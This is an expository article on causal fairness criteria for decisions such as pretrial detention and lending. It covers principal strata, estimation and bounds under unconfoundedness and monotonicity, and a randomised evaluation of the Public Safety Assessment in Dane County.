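An auditor may want to compare only people who are also alike in some other respect, such as age or number of previous convictions. *Conditional principal fairness* makes the same requirement among people who share chosen covariates W:

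Pr(D | R, W, A) = Pr(D | R, W)

Decisions can satisfy this condition but not the unconditional one, or the other way round.

The conditional form matters partly because groups with different mixes of strata overall may have the same mix among people with the same W. Imai and Jiang prove in their Theorem 4 that if A is independent of R given W, conditional principal fairness implies all three parity measures among people with the same W. If monotonicity also holds, conditional principal fairness is again equivalent to the three measures together. In their courtroom example, a sufficient W consists of historical processes such as slavery and segregation, the characteristics of the arrestee's parents, and the arrestee's own experiences. No court has a record of all that, so the theorem is more useful for explaining why the criteria conflict than for reconciling them.

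The theorem also doesn't justify conditioning on W. Imai and Jiang warn that if the covariates are good stand-ins for the protected attribute, a conditional criterion can permit discrimination against the people it should protect. In a hypothetical city with 100 safe arrestees in each of two racial groups, a judge detains 40% of those from the south and 10% of those from the north, whatever their race. If 80 of the arrestees in Group A but only 20 of those in Group B live in the south, the judge detains 34 safe people in Group A and 16 in Group B. These decisions satisfy the criterion conditional on neighbourhood but fail the unconditional one. If the city were completely segregated, any decisions would pass the conditional criterion, because no neighbourhood would contain members of both groups to compare.

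Ichino and colleagues describe the same problem in schools. Suppose teachers are less likely to recommend pupils from poorer families for the harder track, but ignore whether a pupil is an immigrant. If immigrants tend to be poorer, teachers will recommend fewer of them than equally able natives, but the disparity will disappear among pupils with similar family incomes. Both results are correct. An auditor who reports only the second treats income as an acceptable reason for the difference, and no statistical test can establish whether it is acceptable.

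### One potential outcome or both

*Counterfactual equalized odds*, the criterion that Coston and colleagues proposed for risk scores, sorts people by Y(0) alone. Applied to decisions, it requires that

Pr(D | Y(0), A) = Pr(D | Y(0))

The decisions in the courtroom table fail this test. Among people who would offend if released, the judge detained 190 of 290 in Group A (66%) and 160 of 260 in Group B (62%). Among those who would not, the judge detained 60 of 210 in Group A (29%) and 60 of 240 in Group B (25%). People who would offend if released include both the preventable and the dangerous, and Group A has a higher proportion of the dangerous.

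By Imai and Jiang's Theorem 3, principal fairness implies counterfactual equalized odds if Y(1) is independent of A given Y(0). This condition holds when, among people who would behave the same way if released, the same share of each group would offend if detained. The table's data don't meet this condition, because detention would fail to stop 52% of Group A's would-be offenders and 38% of Group B's. If nobody could offend in detention, the two criteria would be identical.

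Decisions can also pass counterfactual equalized odds and fail principal fairness. Suppose two groups each have 25 preventable and 25 dangerous people. The judge detains 20 preventable and 10 dangerous people in the first group, and 10 preventable and 20 dangerous people in the second. In each group, the judge detains 30 of the 50 people who would offend if released, but detention prevents 20 crimes in the first group and 10 in the second.

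The single-outcome criterion still has a good deal to recommend it. In the example of identical records, it would reveal that the judge detained 20% of safe people in one group and 33% in the other, because when there is no backlash stratum, everyone who would not offend on release is safe. It also suits a risk score better than a decision. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) notes that many or most risk tools don't provide a separate score for what would happen under the intervention. A score that estimates risk on release should be checked against behaviour on release. Principal fairness adds most when the question is how officials use the intervention, and when the intervention works for some people and fails for others. (Benefit fairness, a related criterion, groups people by how much they can expect to gain from the intervention.)

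The name "counterfactual equalized odds" is ambiguous. Nilforoshan and colleagues define it using Y(1) because their example is college admissions, where the outcome is whether an applicant would graduate if admitted. With Y(1), the decisions in the courtroom table almost meet the criterion. The judge detained 71% of the people in each group who would offend in detention, and 34% of those who would not in one group and 33% in the other. Auditors therefore need to state which potential outcome they used.

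### Changing the person's race instead of the decision

All the criteria so far depend on what would happen if the *decision* were different. Nilforoshan and colleagues distinguish them from a second family of causal criteria, which depend on what would happen if the person's protected attribute were different. The best known of these is counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A decision about a Black arrestee is counterfactually fair if the arrestee would have received the same decision had they been white and had everything else in their life that race affected changed accordingly. Imai and Jiang write the population version as Pr{D(a) = 1} = Pr{D(a′) = 1}, where D(a) is the decision a person would receive with attribute a.

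Testing this requires a causal model of how race affects the other recorded features. The analyst uses a person's record to infer background factors that race didn't cause, changes the person's race in the model, and recalculates everything that depends on race, including the decision. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also tend to prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge that group, even if it never asks about race. In a simple linear version of the example, using both race and car colour to predict accidents removes the unfairness.

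Neither counterfactual fairness nor principal fairness implies the other, even when the groups have the same mix of strata. Imai and Jiang show this in their Example 1. Each arrestee has a number X, spread evenly between 0 and 1, that is unrelated to how the arrestee would respond to detention. An arrestee's chance of belonging to group 1 rather than group 0 is X, so members of group 1 tend to have higher values of X. In both groups, 30% of people are safe, 30% dangerous, 20% preventable and 20% backlash. The judge detains anyone whose X reaches a cutoff.

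| Rule | Cutoff, group 1 | Cutoff, group 0 | Detained in every stratum, group 1 | Detained in every stratum, group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cutoffs | 0.8 | 0.4 | 36% | 36% |
| One cutoff | 0.4 | 0.4 | 84% | 36% |

The separate cutoffs satisfy principal fairness but violate counterfactual fairness. With X unchanged, they would detain 20% of arrestees if everyone belonged to group 1 and 60% if everyone belonged to group 0. The single cutoff satisfies counterfactual fairness because it ignores race, but it uses a number with no predictive value to detain 84% of one group and 36% of the other.

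Both results are uncomfortable, because principal fairness permits a judge to apply an openly racial cutoff if the rates come out equal, and counterfactual fairness permits a large and pointless disparity. Kusner and colleagues partly answer the second problem by recommending that protection extend to anything that causes the protected attribute, as a mother's race helps determine her child's. If X were such a cause, the single cutoff would fail their test as well.

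Critics of the second family have long objected that nobody can say exactly what changing a person's race would involve. Researchers sometimes avoid this problem by changing only how a decision-maker perceives race, for instance by putting a different name on a job application. Coston and colleagues raise a more practical objection. A girl might be likely to fail an exam because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. If the school treated her as if she had always been male, she would seem not to need a tutor, and the school would withhold help that discrimination had made necessary. This objection is strong when the intervention is a benefit, but much weaker when it is detention, because discounting the effects of past discrimination would then spare people a burden.

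Principal fairness has the opposite weakness, because it takes people's strata as given, regardless of how they got there. Kusner and colleagues describe borrowers who default because prejudiced employers would not hire them. Their risk of default is real but results from injustice. A lender could satisfy principal fairness and still refuse these borrowers more often than other applicants, because more of them would belong to the stratum that defaults if given a loan. Someone who thinks the lender should correct for that injustice will find principal fairness too weak, but someone who thinks the lender is responsible only for its own treatment of applicants may find it about right.

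*Path-specific fairness*, a compromise within the second family, allows race to influence a decision by some routes but not others. In an example from Nilforoshan and colleagues, a college might accept that race affects admissions through applicants' preparation for college, but object to any effect through test scores that reflect access to test coaching. The college would have to justify which routes it allows, much as an auditor has to justify each covariate in W.

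### The choice of outcome

Principal strata depend on the outcome the auditor chooses, so decisions can be fair for one outcome and unfair for another. The judges in Imai's study had to consider the risks that an arrestee would miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. The same arrestee may be in the safe stratum for one of these outcomes and the preventable stratum for another.

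Suppose two groups each contain 100 arrestees, none of whom would commit a new crime whatever the judge decided. The judge detains 20 in each group, which is principally fair with respect to new crime. Now suppose that 20 people in Group A and 40 in Group B would miss court if released, and that everyone the judge detained was one of these people. With respect to missed court dates, the judge has detained everyone in Group A's preventable stratum but only half of Group B's.

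The definition of the outcome can also affect how people are grouped. Ichino and colleagues count pupils as having completed a harder track even if they took extra years. A pupil who would finish late could be "helpable" under that definition and "always low" under one that required finishing on time. Their conclusions about test scores were much the same when they tried the stricter definition. Trying a second definition in this way would be a useful check for any similar audit.

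A further difficulty is that court data include only the crimes that police detect. Kusner and colleagues describe a city where some neighbourhoods have more arrests because they have more police, and where a clean record may only mean that the person was not caught. Two arrestees who would behave identically on release could then fall into different strata because police patrol only one of their streets. If the patrolled streets are mostly home to one racial group, a judge could detain more of that group and still satisfy principal fairness with respect to recorded crime.

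## Estimating fairness within groups that cannot be observed

To check for principal fairness, an auditor needs to know what share of the safe, preventable and dangerous people a judge detained, but nobody knows which people were which. In the example of identical records, two groups of 100 arrestees had the same decisions and outcomes, yet the judge had detained 20% of the safe people in Group A and 33% of those in Group B. Imai and Jiang show how to estimate these rates from court records under two assumptions, one about how the judge chose whom to detain and the other about how detention affects people.

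### Estimating what the other decision would have done

The first assumption, *unconfoundedness*, is that the decision is unrelated to the potential outcomes among people with the same recorded information X. This holds if X contains everything the judge used. The behaviour of released people then shows how detained people with the same X would have behaved if released. The comparison also requires *overlap*, meaning that people with each value of X had some chance of either decision.

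Suppose the judge looks only at whether an arrestee in Group A has a short or a long criminal record:

| | Short record | Long record |
|---|---|---|
| People | 65 | 35 |
| Detained | 13 | 28 |
| Detained people who offended | 0 (0%) | 16 (57%) |
| Released | 52 | 7 |
| Released people who offended | 12 (23%) | 7 (100%) |

If the judge had released everyone, 15 of the 65 people with short records (23%) would have offended, and so would all 35 people with long records, for a total of 50 out of 100. If the judge had detained everyone, nobody with a short record would have offended, but 20 of the 35 people with long records (57%) would have.

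Imai and Jiang call these two rates m0 and m1. The first is the share of a group that would offend if the judge released everyone, and the second is the share that would offend if the judge detained everyone. Formally,

m_d(A) = E{Pr(Y = 1 | D = d, X) | A}

where E is an average over the group's mix of recorded features. In Group A, m0 is 50% and m1 is 20%. Suppose that the same kind of calculation gives 40% and 20% in Group B.

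### From two offence rates to three detention rates

The second assumption is monotonicity (detention never causes a crime), which rules out the backlash stratum. By Imai and Jiang's Theorem 5, the safe share of a group is then 1 − m0, the dangerous share is m1 and the preventable share is m0 − m1. Group A is 50% safe, 30% preventable and 20% dangerous, and Group B is 60% safe, 20% preventable and 20% dangerous. An auditor can also use these shares to check whether two groups have the same mix of strata, the condition under which principal fairness and the parity measures agree.

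Corollary 2 of the same paper gives the detention rate in each stratum:

Pr(D = 1 | safe, A) = 1 − Pr(D = 0, Y = 0 | A) / (1 − m0)

Pr(D = 1 | preventable, A) = (m0 − Pr(Y = 1 | A)) / (m0 − m1)

Pr(D = 1 | dangerous, A) = Pr(D = 1, Y = 1 | A) / m1

The first formula works because everyone who went free and did not offend is safe. Dividing their number by the number of safe people gives the share of safe people whom the judge released. The third works because everyone who offended in detention is dangerous. In the second, the numerator is the number of offences that would have happened if everyone had gone free, minus the number that did happen. This is the number of offences that detention prevented, which equals the number of preventable people whom the judge detained.

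| Stratum | Detention rate, Group A | Detention rate, Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 − 0.40/0.50 = 20% | 1 − 0.40/0.60 = 33% |
| Preventable | (0.50 − 0.35)/(0.50 − 0.20) = 50% | (0.40 − 0.35)/(0.40 − 0.20) = 25% |
| Dangerous | 0.16/0.20 = 80% | 0.16/0.20 = 80% |

These match the true rates in the example, although the auditor still can't classify everyone. Of the 100 people in each group, 40 are certainly safe and 16 are certainly dangerous. The 25 who did not offend in detention may be safe or preventable, and the 19 who offended after release may be preventable or dangerous.

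The two groups' calculations differ only in m0, so the finding of unfairness depends entirely on that estimate. The preventable rate is especially sensitive to it because the rate's denominator is the difference between two estimates. If an auditor estimated m0 in Group B at 42% instead of 40%, the preventable rate would rise from 25% to 32%.

The formulas also hold among people who have the same values for any of the covariates in X, so an auditor can use them to check conditional principal fairness.

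### When the judge knows more than the record

Unconfoundedness is a strong assumption for human decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* points out that a judge may learn at the hearing whether an arrestee has a job, has family nearby or has lived in the area for a long time. If such facts also help to predict crime and are missing from the data, the behaviour of released people does not reliably show what detained people would have done if released.

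In the table of criminal records, the calculation assumes that 3 of the 13 detained people with short records would have offended on release, because 23% of those released did. But perhaps the judge detained those 13 because of something they said in court, and all of them would have offended. Then m0 would be 60% rather than 50%, only 40 people in Group A would be safe, and the judge would have detained none of them.

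An auditor who doubts unconfoundedness can still bound m0 and m1. If monotonicity holds, everyone who offended would also have offended if released, so m0 is at least 35%. It is at most 60%, because 40 people were released and did not offend. By similar reasoning, m1 is between 16% and 35%. Both groups have the same record, so they have the same bounds. The judge may have detained between 0% and 38% of safe people in either group, so the auditor cannot tell whether the rates differ.

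A *sensitivity analysis* offers a compromise by testing how large a violation of the assumption would change the conclusion. *Experimental Evaluation* uses a statistical model in which ρ is the correlation between unrecorded influences on the judge's decision and unrecorded influences on the arrestee's risk. Unconfoundedness corresponds to ρ = 0. The paper repeats its estimates for a pretrial trial with ρ at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, and finds them broadly stable, though very uncertain for women. This is somewhat reassuring, but the true value of ρ can't be determined from the data, and 0.3 may not be the worst case.

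The data can sometimes show that the assumptions are wrong. If detained people offend more often than released people with the same recorded characteristics, the formula gives a negative share of preventable people. Unless this is sampling error, unconfoundedness or monotonicity must be false. Passing this test is only weak evidence for the assumptions, because the data can pass even when they are false. For example, the data would look the same if all 13 of the detained people with short records would have offended on release.

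### When detention causes crime

Monotonicity can fail as well. *Experimental Evaluation* notes that struggling to raise bail money may lead an arrestee to turn to crime. The assumption is also doubtful outside the courts. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (2023) gives the example of cancer surgery, where monotonicity would mean that no patient does worse with surgery than without it.

If detention can cause crime, Group B's data fit a quite different set of strata equally well:

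| Stratum | Group B, people | Group B, detained | Detention rate in Group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 | 10 (20%) | 20% |
| Preventable | 30 | 15 (50%) | 50% |
| Dangerous | 10 | 6 (60%) | 80% |
| Backlash | 10 | 10 (100%) | Nobody in stratum |

As before, 40% of the group would offend on release (the preventable and the dangerous) and 20% would offend in detention (the dangerous and the backlash). The judge still detains 41 people, of whom 16 offend, and releases 59, of whom 19 offend. But the gaps between the groups in the safe and preventable strata disappear, and a new gap appears in the dangerous stratum, where the judge is harsher on Group A. An auditor who assumed monotonicity would have wrongly found unfairness in the safe and preventable strata and missed it in the dangerous stratum.

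More data would not settle which table is right, and neither would an experiment. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* proves that, without further assumptions, neither observational nor experimental data can establish whether decisions satisfy principal fairness. A randomised experiment reveals how many people would offend under each decision, but it can't show how many would offend under both. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, illustrate the problem with a treatment that raises survival from 40% to 60%. It may save 20% of patients and harm nobody, or it may save 50% and kill 30%. The trial results would be identical. (Statisticians also disagree about whether fairness should depend on such joint potential outcomes at all.)

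### Bounds on the backlash stratum

Even without monotonicity, the data rule out some possibilities. If b is the share of people in the backlash stratum, the other shares are

safe = 1 − m0 − b, preventable = m0 − m1 + b, dangerous = m1 − b

None of these can be negative, so b is at most the smaller of 1 − m0 and m1. In Group B, that puts b between 0% and 20%. Trying every combination that fits the group's four cells gives detention rates of 9% to 36% for safe people, 21% to 58% for preventable people, and 0% to 100% for dangerous people. Group A's rates under monotonicity (20%, 50% and 80%) all lie within these ranges. If Group B had 14 backlash people and the judge detained 11 of them, its rates would be 20%, 47% and 83%, close enough to Group A's that the judge would look almost fair.

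These bounds are wide partly because they ignore what the auditor knows about each person. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) uses all the recorded features to derive the tightest possible bounds on the share of people an intervention harms. The method calculates bounds for people with the same features, then averages them across the population. In Group A, the overall rates alone allow a backlash stratum of up to 20%. But nobody with a short record offended in detention, so detention could not have caused crime among them. Everyone with a long record offended on release, so detention could not have made them worse. The backlash stratum in Group A must therefore be empty, and the auditor doesn't have to assume monotonicity there.

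Real records are rarely as neat as group A's. Kallus proves that an exact answer is possible only when, for every kind of person on whom the policies differ, one of the decisions leads everyone of that kind to the same outcome. The lower bound is also useful when detention raises the offence rate among people of some kind, because the backlash stratum then can't be empty and the bound gives its minimum size. Both bounds assume unconfoundedness and overlap.

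*Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) shows that an auditor can reach the tightest upper bound on the harm rate by dividing people into two suitable categories. The tightest lower bound may need another two-way division. Finding the right division requires good estimates of how each kind of person responds to each decision.

The auditor can narrow the range further by making an assumption about how the two potential outcomes are related. Chen, Harhay and Li (2026), in *Beyond principal ignorability*, express this as an odds ratio:

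θ = (dangerous × safe) / (preventable × backlash)

An infinite θ corresponds to monotonicity. At θ = 1 the two potential outcomes are independent, so knowing what a person would do on release does not help predict what they would do in detention. At θ = 0 the outcomes are as negatively related as the data allow. Once the auditor chooses θ, m0 and m1 determine the size of every stratum. In Group B, θ = 1 would put 12% of people in the backlash stratum.

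Wu and Wang report that assuming a positive relationship is often reasonable and can tighten the bounds considerably. The assumption seems plausible for crime, since people who would offend on release are probably more likely than others to offend in jail. For Group B, it would reduce the largest possible backlash stratum from 20% to 12%. But the alternative table, which has a backlash stratum of 10%, would still be possible because its θ is about 1.7. The auditor would also have to assume something about how often the judge detained backlash people, because θ determines only how many there are. The auditor could assume that the judge detained every type at the same rate among people with the same recorded features.

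### Software that always makes the same choice

Judges often treat similar people differently, so overlap usually holds, but nobody can be sure that the record contains everything the judges noticed. When software makes the decision alone, its logged inputs include everything that influenced the choice, so unconfoundedness is credible. But many such systems are deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same decision and there is no overlap.

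Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) explain in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* that governments often choose deterministic rules because they are transparent. They study the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for US judges that adds up points and compares the total with a threshold. A violent current charge adds two points towards its warning of violent crime, or three if the arrestee is 20 or younger, and the warning appears at four points. Because the rule is deterministic, no arrestee had any chance of a different recommendation. This lack of overlap affects the recommendation but not the judge's own decision, because the judge could still disagree with the recommendation.

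Suppose instead that software made the final decision, releasing everyone with a short record and detaining everyone with a long one. Nobody could then observe how people with long records behave on release. Unconfoundedness would hold but would not help, and the auditor could obtain only the same kind of bounds as for a judge with secret information.

The most reliable solution is a *randomised holdout*, in which a random share of cases is decided by chance. It gives m0 and m1 for each group without any assumption about what the decision-maker knew. Some people receive a worse decision than they otherwise would, which is easier to accept for a training course than for jail. A holdout can also randomise in only one direction. Under monotonicity, the formula for safe people uses m0 but not m1, so a court could release a random few of the people whom the software would detain, without detaining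 anyone at random, and still learn whether the software treats safe people equally. Even a holdout that randomises in both directions doesn't reveal the size of the backlash stratum.

*Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) describes algorithms already in use that try out different options on customers partly by chance, which lets analysts use the logs much like data from an experiment. It also shows that deterministic algorithms can provide evidence at the cutoff where the decision switches. People just on either side are nearly alike but receive different decisions, so comparing them reveals the effect of the decision. This burdens nobody, but it applies only to people near the cutoff, and most safe people may be far below it. If Group A's members are mostly near the cutoff while Group B's are not, the comparison covers a typical part of Group A and an unusual part of Group B.

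The auditor can also compare decision-makers. If a rota assigns cases to judges effectively at random, each judge sees a similar mix of arrestees. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100, of whom 36 offend. Even if nothing is known about the ten in jail, m0 must be between 36% and 46%. If a strict judge releases 50 out of 100, of whom 10 offend, the range is 10% to 60%. Since m0 should be the same for both judges' arrestees, the auditor can use the narrower range for everyone. *Experimental Evaluation* combines information in this way from hearings where the judge did and did not see a risk score. The same comparison could be made between two versions of a program, each handling a random half of the cases. The method fails if the decision-makers affect people in other ways, for instance if the strict judge also imposes closer supervision on those released.

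When none of these is available, Ben-Michael and colleagues extrapolate. Many models can fit the observed outcomes equally well and still give different predictions for people who never receive the other decision. The researchers therefore limit how outcomes can vary with a person's features, find the full range of results consistent with those limits, and plan for the worst case in that range. This requires no experiment and can cover everyone, but the answer depends on limits that can't be fully checked against the data. Tighter limits give a more precise answer that is also more likely to be wrong, and an auditor who keeps them loose may learn very little.

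### Missing outcomes for people refused

A lender can find out whether an applicant will repay a loan only by approving it. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*, where "label" means the outcome that a model tries to predict. It also arises in health care, where some outcomes are recorded only for patients who received treatment.

This case is easier than detention in one respect, because an applicant who is refused a loan can't default on it. If refusal is the intervention (D = 1) and default is the unwanted outcome (Y = 1), then Y(1) is zero for everyone. *Experimental Evaluation* calls this assumption *strong monotonicity*. Under it, m1 is zero and the backlash stratum is empty, which leaves only two strata, people who would repay a loan and people who would not.

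But m0, the default rate if the lender approved everyone, may be almost unknown. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants and 6 of the 60 default. If all 40 refused applicants would have repaid, m0 is 6%, and the lender refused 40 of the 94 people who would have repaid (43%). If all 40 would have defaulted, m0 is 46%, and the lender refused nobody who would have repaid. The usual compromise is to assume that the missing outcomes resemble the recorded ones. If the refused applicants would also have defaulted 10% of the time, the lender refused 36 of the 90 people who would have repaid (40%).

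*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) makes this kind of assumption with an *imputation model*, which predicts the missing outcomes so that an auditor can calculate outcome-based fairness measures for the whole population. The predictions are least reliable for applicants unlike anyone the lender has approved, and they may be systematically too optimistic if the lender used information that the model lacks.

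Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, look for conclusions that hold whatever the missing outcomes are. They judge rules by their error rate in each group and by the gap in decision rates between groups. For some existing rules, they can prove that a particular alternative would be more accurate for both groups and no less fair, however the refused applicants would have behaved. Such a proof could matter in US employment law, where an otherwise justified selection procedure may be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well. It doesn't show that either rule satisfies principal fairness.

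Strong monotonicity also depends on the choice of outcome. A refused applicant can't default on the loan, but may fall behind on the rent. Imai and Jiang give the effect of lending on household finances as a case where the outcome under both decisions matters. An auditor who chose that outcome would need to estimate m1 and consider all four strata again.

### What the newest bounds assume

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 extend this approach, which statisticians call *partial identification* because the data narrow the answer to a range. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) divides harm by its route. For example, detention might lead to crime directly, through a fight in jail, or indirectly, through the loss of a job. The effects of different routes can cancel out. In the paper's example, the direct route harms half the population and the indirect route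 harms the other half, yet nobody is worse off overall.

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) calculate bounds on measures of counterfactual fairness, which concern a change in the person's race rather than in the decision. They applied their method to COMPAS scores and found that changing race to African-American raised the score through a "spurious" effect, one that runs through common causes of race and the score.

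Chen and colleagues designed their method for the effects of a treatment within strata, as in medical trials. Besides θ, the method has a setting for how strongly a hidden factor could influence both a person's stratum and the outcome. As the assumed influence grows, the bounds widen towards the worst case. They also calculate how strong this influence would have to be to explain away an effect.

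| Method | What it bounds | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* | Share of people harmed | Unconfoundedness; overlap |
| Yan and colleagues | Share harmed by each route | Unconfoundedness for both the intervention and the intermediate step; overlap for both |
| Chen and colleagues | Treatment effects within strata | Unconfounded treatment; a chosen θ; a limit on hidden factors |
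| Liu and colleagues | Best available trade-offs between fairness and accuracy | For some measures, none about whose outcomes are missing; for an exact answer, that missing outcomes resemble recorded ones, plus overlap |
| Rho and colleagues | Counterfactual fairness | Variables with a limited number of values; causal diagrams learned from data and checked against expert knowledge |

None of these methods was designed to measure principal fairness. Chen and colleagues' θ applies directly to the size of the strata, but not to the detention rates within them. Rho and colleagues' algorithm may be the most adaptable, because it can bound any probability that involves potential outcomes, including detention rates within strata. An auditor would still need a credible causal diagram of how the judge or system reached its decisions, and the resulting range might be too wide to distinguish a fair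 decision-maker from an unfair one.

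## Field studies, and the dispute over their method

Researchers have used principal strata to study decisions in a Wisconsin court and in Dutch primary schools. People made the decisions in both places, and the researchers examined how extra information changed those decisions. The court study led to a dispute among statisticians about whether to estimate what happens within principal strata at all.

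### The Dane County trial

The Public Safety Assessment is a points-based score that some US judges receive before an arrestee's first hearing. It rates the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, each from one to six, and adds a yes-or-no warning of violent crime. It uses the arrestee's age and nine facts about their criminal history, but not race or sex. A second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation on bail. The score is simple enough to work out by hand, but its designers derived it by applying machine learning to past cases, according to the slides for *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*.

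Imai's team tested the score in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered the cases as they came in. If the number was even, court staff gave the judge a printout of the ratings, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them; otherwise the judge decided without it. Prosecutors couldn't time a charge to obtain or avoid a score, because only the clerk knew which numbers were pending. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence about the arrestee's ties to the area.

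The first analysis, in *Experimental Evaluation*, covers 1,891 people from the trial's first 12 months, each followed for a year. The judge saw the score in 948 of these cases. In each case the judge could accept a signature bond, which is only a promise to return to court, or demand a cash deposit. The analysis treats a cash bond as the intervention and separates small cash bonds from large ones at $1,000.

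Some people given a cash bond pay it and go home, while some given a signature bond stay in jail because another authority wants them held. Of the 219 people with large cash bonds, 31 committed a new crime and 32 missed a court date. The strata in this trial therefore describe how people respond to bail rather than to detention. Safe people need no deposit, a small deposit would stop the "easily preventable", only a large one would stop the "preventable", and neither would stop the dangerous (the paper's term is "risky"). For missed court dates and new crimes, the paper estimates that roughly 68% of people are safe, 5% easily preventable and 8% preventable, which leaves about 19% dangerous. For violent crime, it estimates that more than 93% are safe.

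### What randomising the advice can show

The trial randomised which cases came with a score and left the bail decision to the judge. Cases with and without a score are therefore alike on average, so a difference between them beyond chance is an effect of the score. But people given cash bonds are not comparable to people given signature bonds, because the judge chose who got which.

Inference about strata also requires an *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that the score affects an arrestee's behaviour only through the bail decision. This is plausible because most arrestees would not know or care whether the judge had the score. The assumption would fail if the score led the judge to order drug tests or monitoring, conditions that the analysis ignores.

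If monotonicity also holds, the trial can show the direction of the score's effect in each stratum. The counts for new crime, with small and large cash bonds combined, illustrate how:

| | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Cash bond, no new crime | 185 (19.6%) | 186 (19.6%) |
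| Cash bond, new crime | 53 (5.6%) | 57 (6.0%) |

Everyone in the first row is safe, and that row grew by 0.7 points. Both halves of the trial should contain the same share of safe people, so the judge must have imposed fewer cash bonds on them when the score was available. Everyone in the last row is dangerous, and that row grew by 0.4 points, so dangerous people received more cash bonds. Total new crime fell by 0.7 points, so preventable people also received more cash bonds.

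These results are far too small to distinguish from chance, although they are in the direction a useful score should produce, with fewer cash bonds for safe people and more for preventable people. The 95% interval for the change in new crime runs from about −5 to +3 points.

The size of an effect within a stratum depends on how many people the stratum contains. Without further assumptions, the safe stratum could hold from 53% to 72% of the people in the trial. The 0.7 points would then mean that a safe person's chance of a cash bond fell by about one point. To get exact estimates, and to compare men with women in the same stratum, the paper assumes unconfoundedness. That assumption concerns how the judge chose bail, so using random case numbers to decide who saw the score doesn't justify it. The fairness results therefore rest on weaker evidence than a randomised trial usually provides.

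The paper measures unfairness in stratum r by

Δ_r(z) = max |Pr{D(z) ≥ d | A = a, R = r} − Pr{D(z) ≥ d | A = a′, R = r}|

where D(z) is the judge's decision with the score (z = 1) or without it (z = 0), and d is a level of bail. The maximum is over pairs of groups and levels of bail. In this trial the largest gap always occurred between signature and cash bonds, so Δ is the difference between two groups' cash-bond rates. If Δ_r(1) is larger than Δ_r(0), the score made decisions in that stratum less fair. Because Δ has no sign, it would register no change if a five-point gap against men became a five-point gap against women.

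A judge who sees the score in half of all cases might learn from it and apply what they learn to the other half. Decisions in the two halves would then look alike even if the score had a large effect. The researchers tested whether the judge decided differently after a hearing day with many scored cases, and found no sign of it (p = 0.71). But the test was weak. In their own simulation, it had an 80% chance of detecting an influence only if it multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7.

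### Results by sex and race

The paper concludes that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what arrestees did afterwards. Without the score, the judge was more likely to impose a cash bond on a man than on a woman in the same stratum, and the gap was generally wider with the score. The increase was largest, and statistically significant, for violent crime in the three strata other than "safe". Among men, the score did not significantly change the gap between white and non-white arrestees in any stratum.

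The violent-crime result depends on very few people. If at least 93% of women are safe with respect to violent crime, the other three strata together contain at most 28 of the trial's 400 women. Nobody can identify these women, so the estimate relies heavily on the statistical model that estimates each person's probability of belonging to each stratum.

The paper plots its estimates within strata and their intervals but does not tabulate them. Its counts do allow a simpler comparison, which ignores strata but needs neither monotonicity nor unconfoundedness:

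| | Cash bonds without the score | Cash bonds with the score | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) | +0.4 (−3.5 to 4.3) |
| Men | 197 of 747 (26.4%) | 210 of 744 (28.2%) | +1.9 (−2.7 to 6.4) |
| Women | 41 of 196 (20.9%) | 33 of 204 (16.2%) | −4.7 (−12.4 to 2.9) |
| White men | 92 of 381 (24.1%) | 100 of 376 (26.6%) | +2.4 (−3.7 to 8.6) |
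| Non-white men | 105 of 366 (28.7%) | 110 of 368 (29.9%) | +1.2 (−5.4 to 7.8) |
| White women | 24 of 115 (20.9%) | 27 of 131 (20.6%) | −0.3 (−10.4 to 9.9) |
| Non-white women | 17 of 81 (21.0%) | 6 of 73 (8.2%) | −12.8 (−23.6 to −1.9) |

The gap between men and women grew from 5.5 to 12.0 points, but the interval for that increase runs from about −2 to +15 points. The gap between white and non-white men shrank slightly, with an interval for the change of −10 to +8 points. "No substantial change by race" therefore means that the trial was too small to detect one, since the data are compatible with a change of several points in either direction.

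Almost all of the fall among women occurred among non-white women. This could easily be due to chance, since non-white women received only 23 cash bonds in the whole trial and the fall is the most striking of several comparisons. The paper did not estimate effects for non-white women separately because there were so few of them. It restricted its racial comparison to men for the same reason, so its finding of no racial effect does not cover women.

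A score that leaves out sex could still widen a gap between the sexes. If women tend to have shorter criminal records than men in the same stratum, they will tend to get lower ratings, and a judge who relies more on the ratings will treat them more leniently. The trial doesn't test this possible explanation.

### What the later analysis changed

The first analysis used about half of the cases and half of the planned follow-up. These data are used "only to illustrate methods, not to draw substantive conclusions", according to the notes to R-universe's *Replication Codes for Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. The paper's abstract, however, describes the wider gender gap as a preliminary finding.

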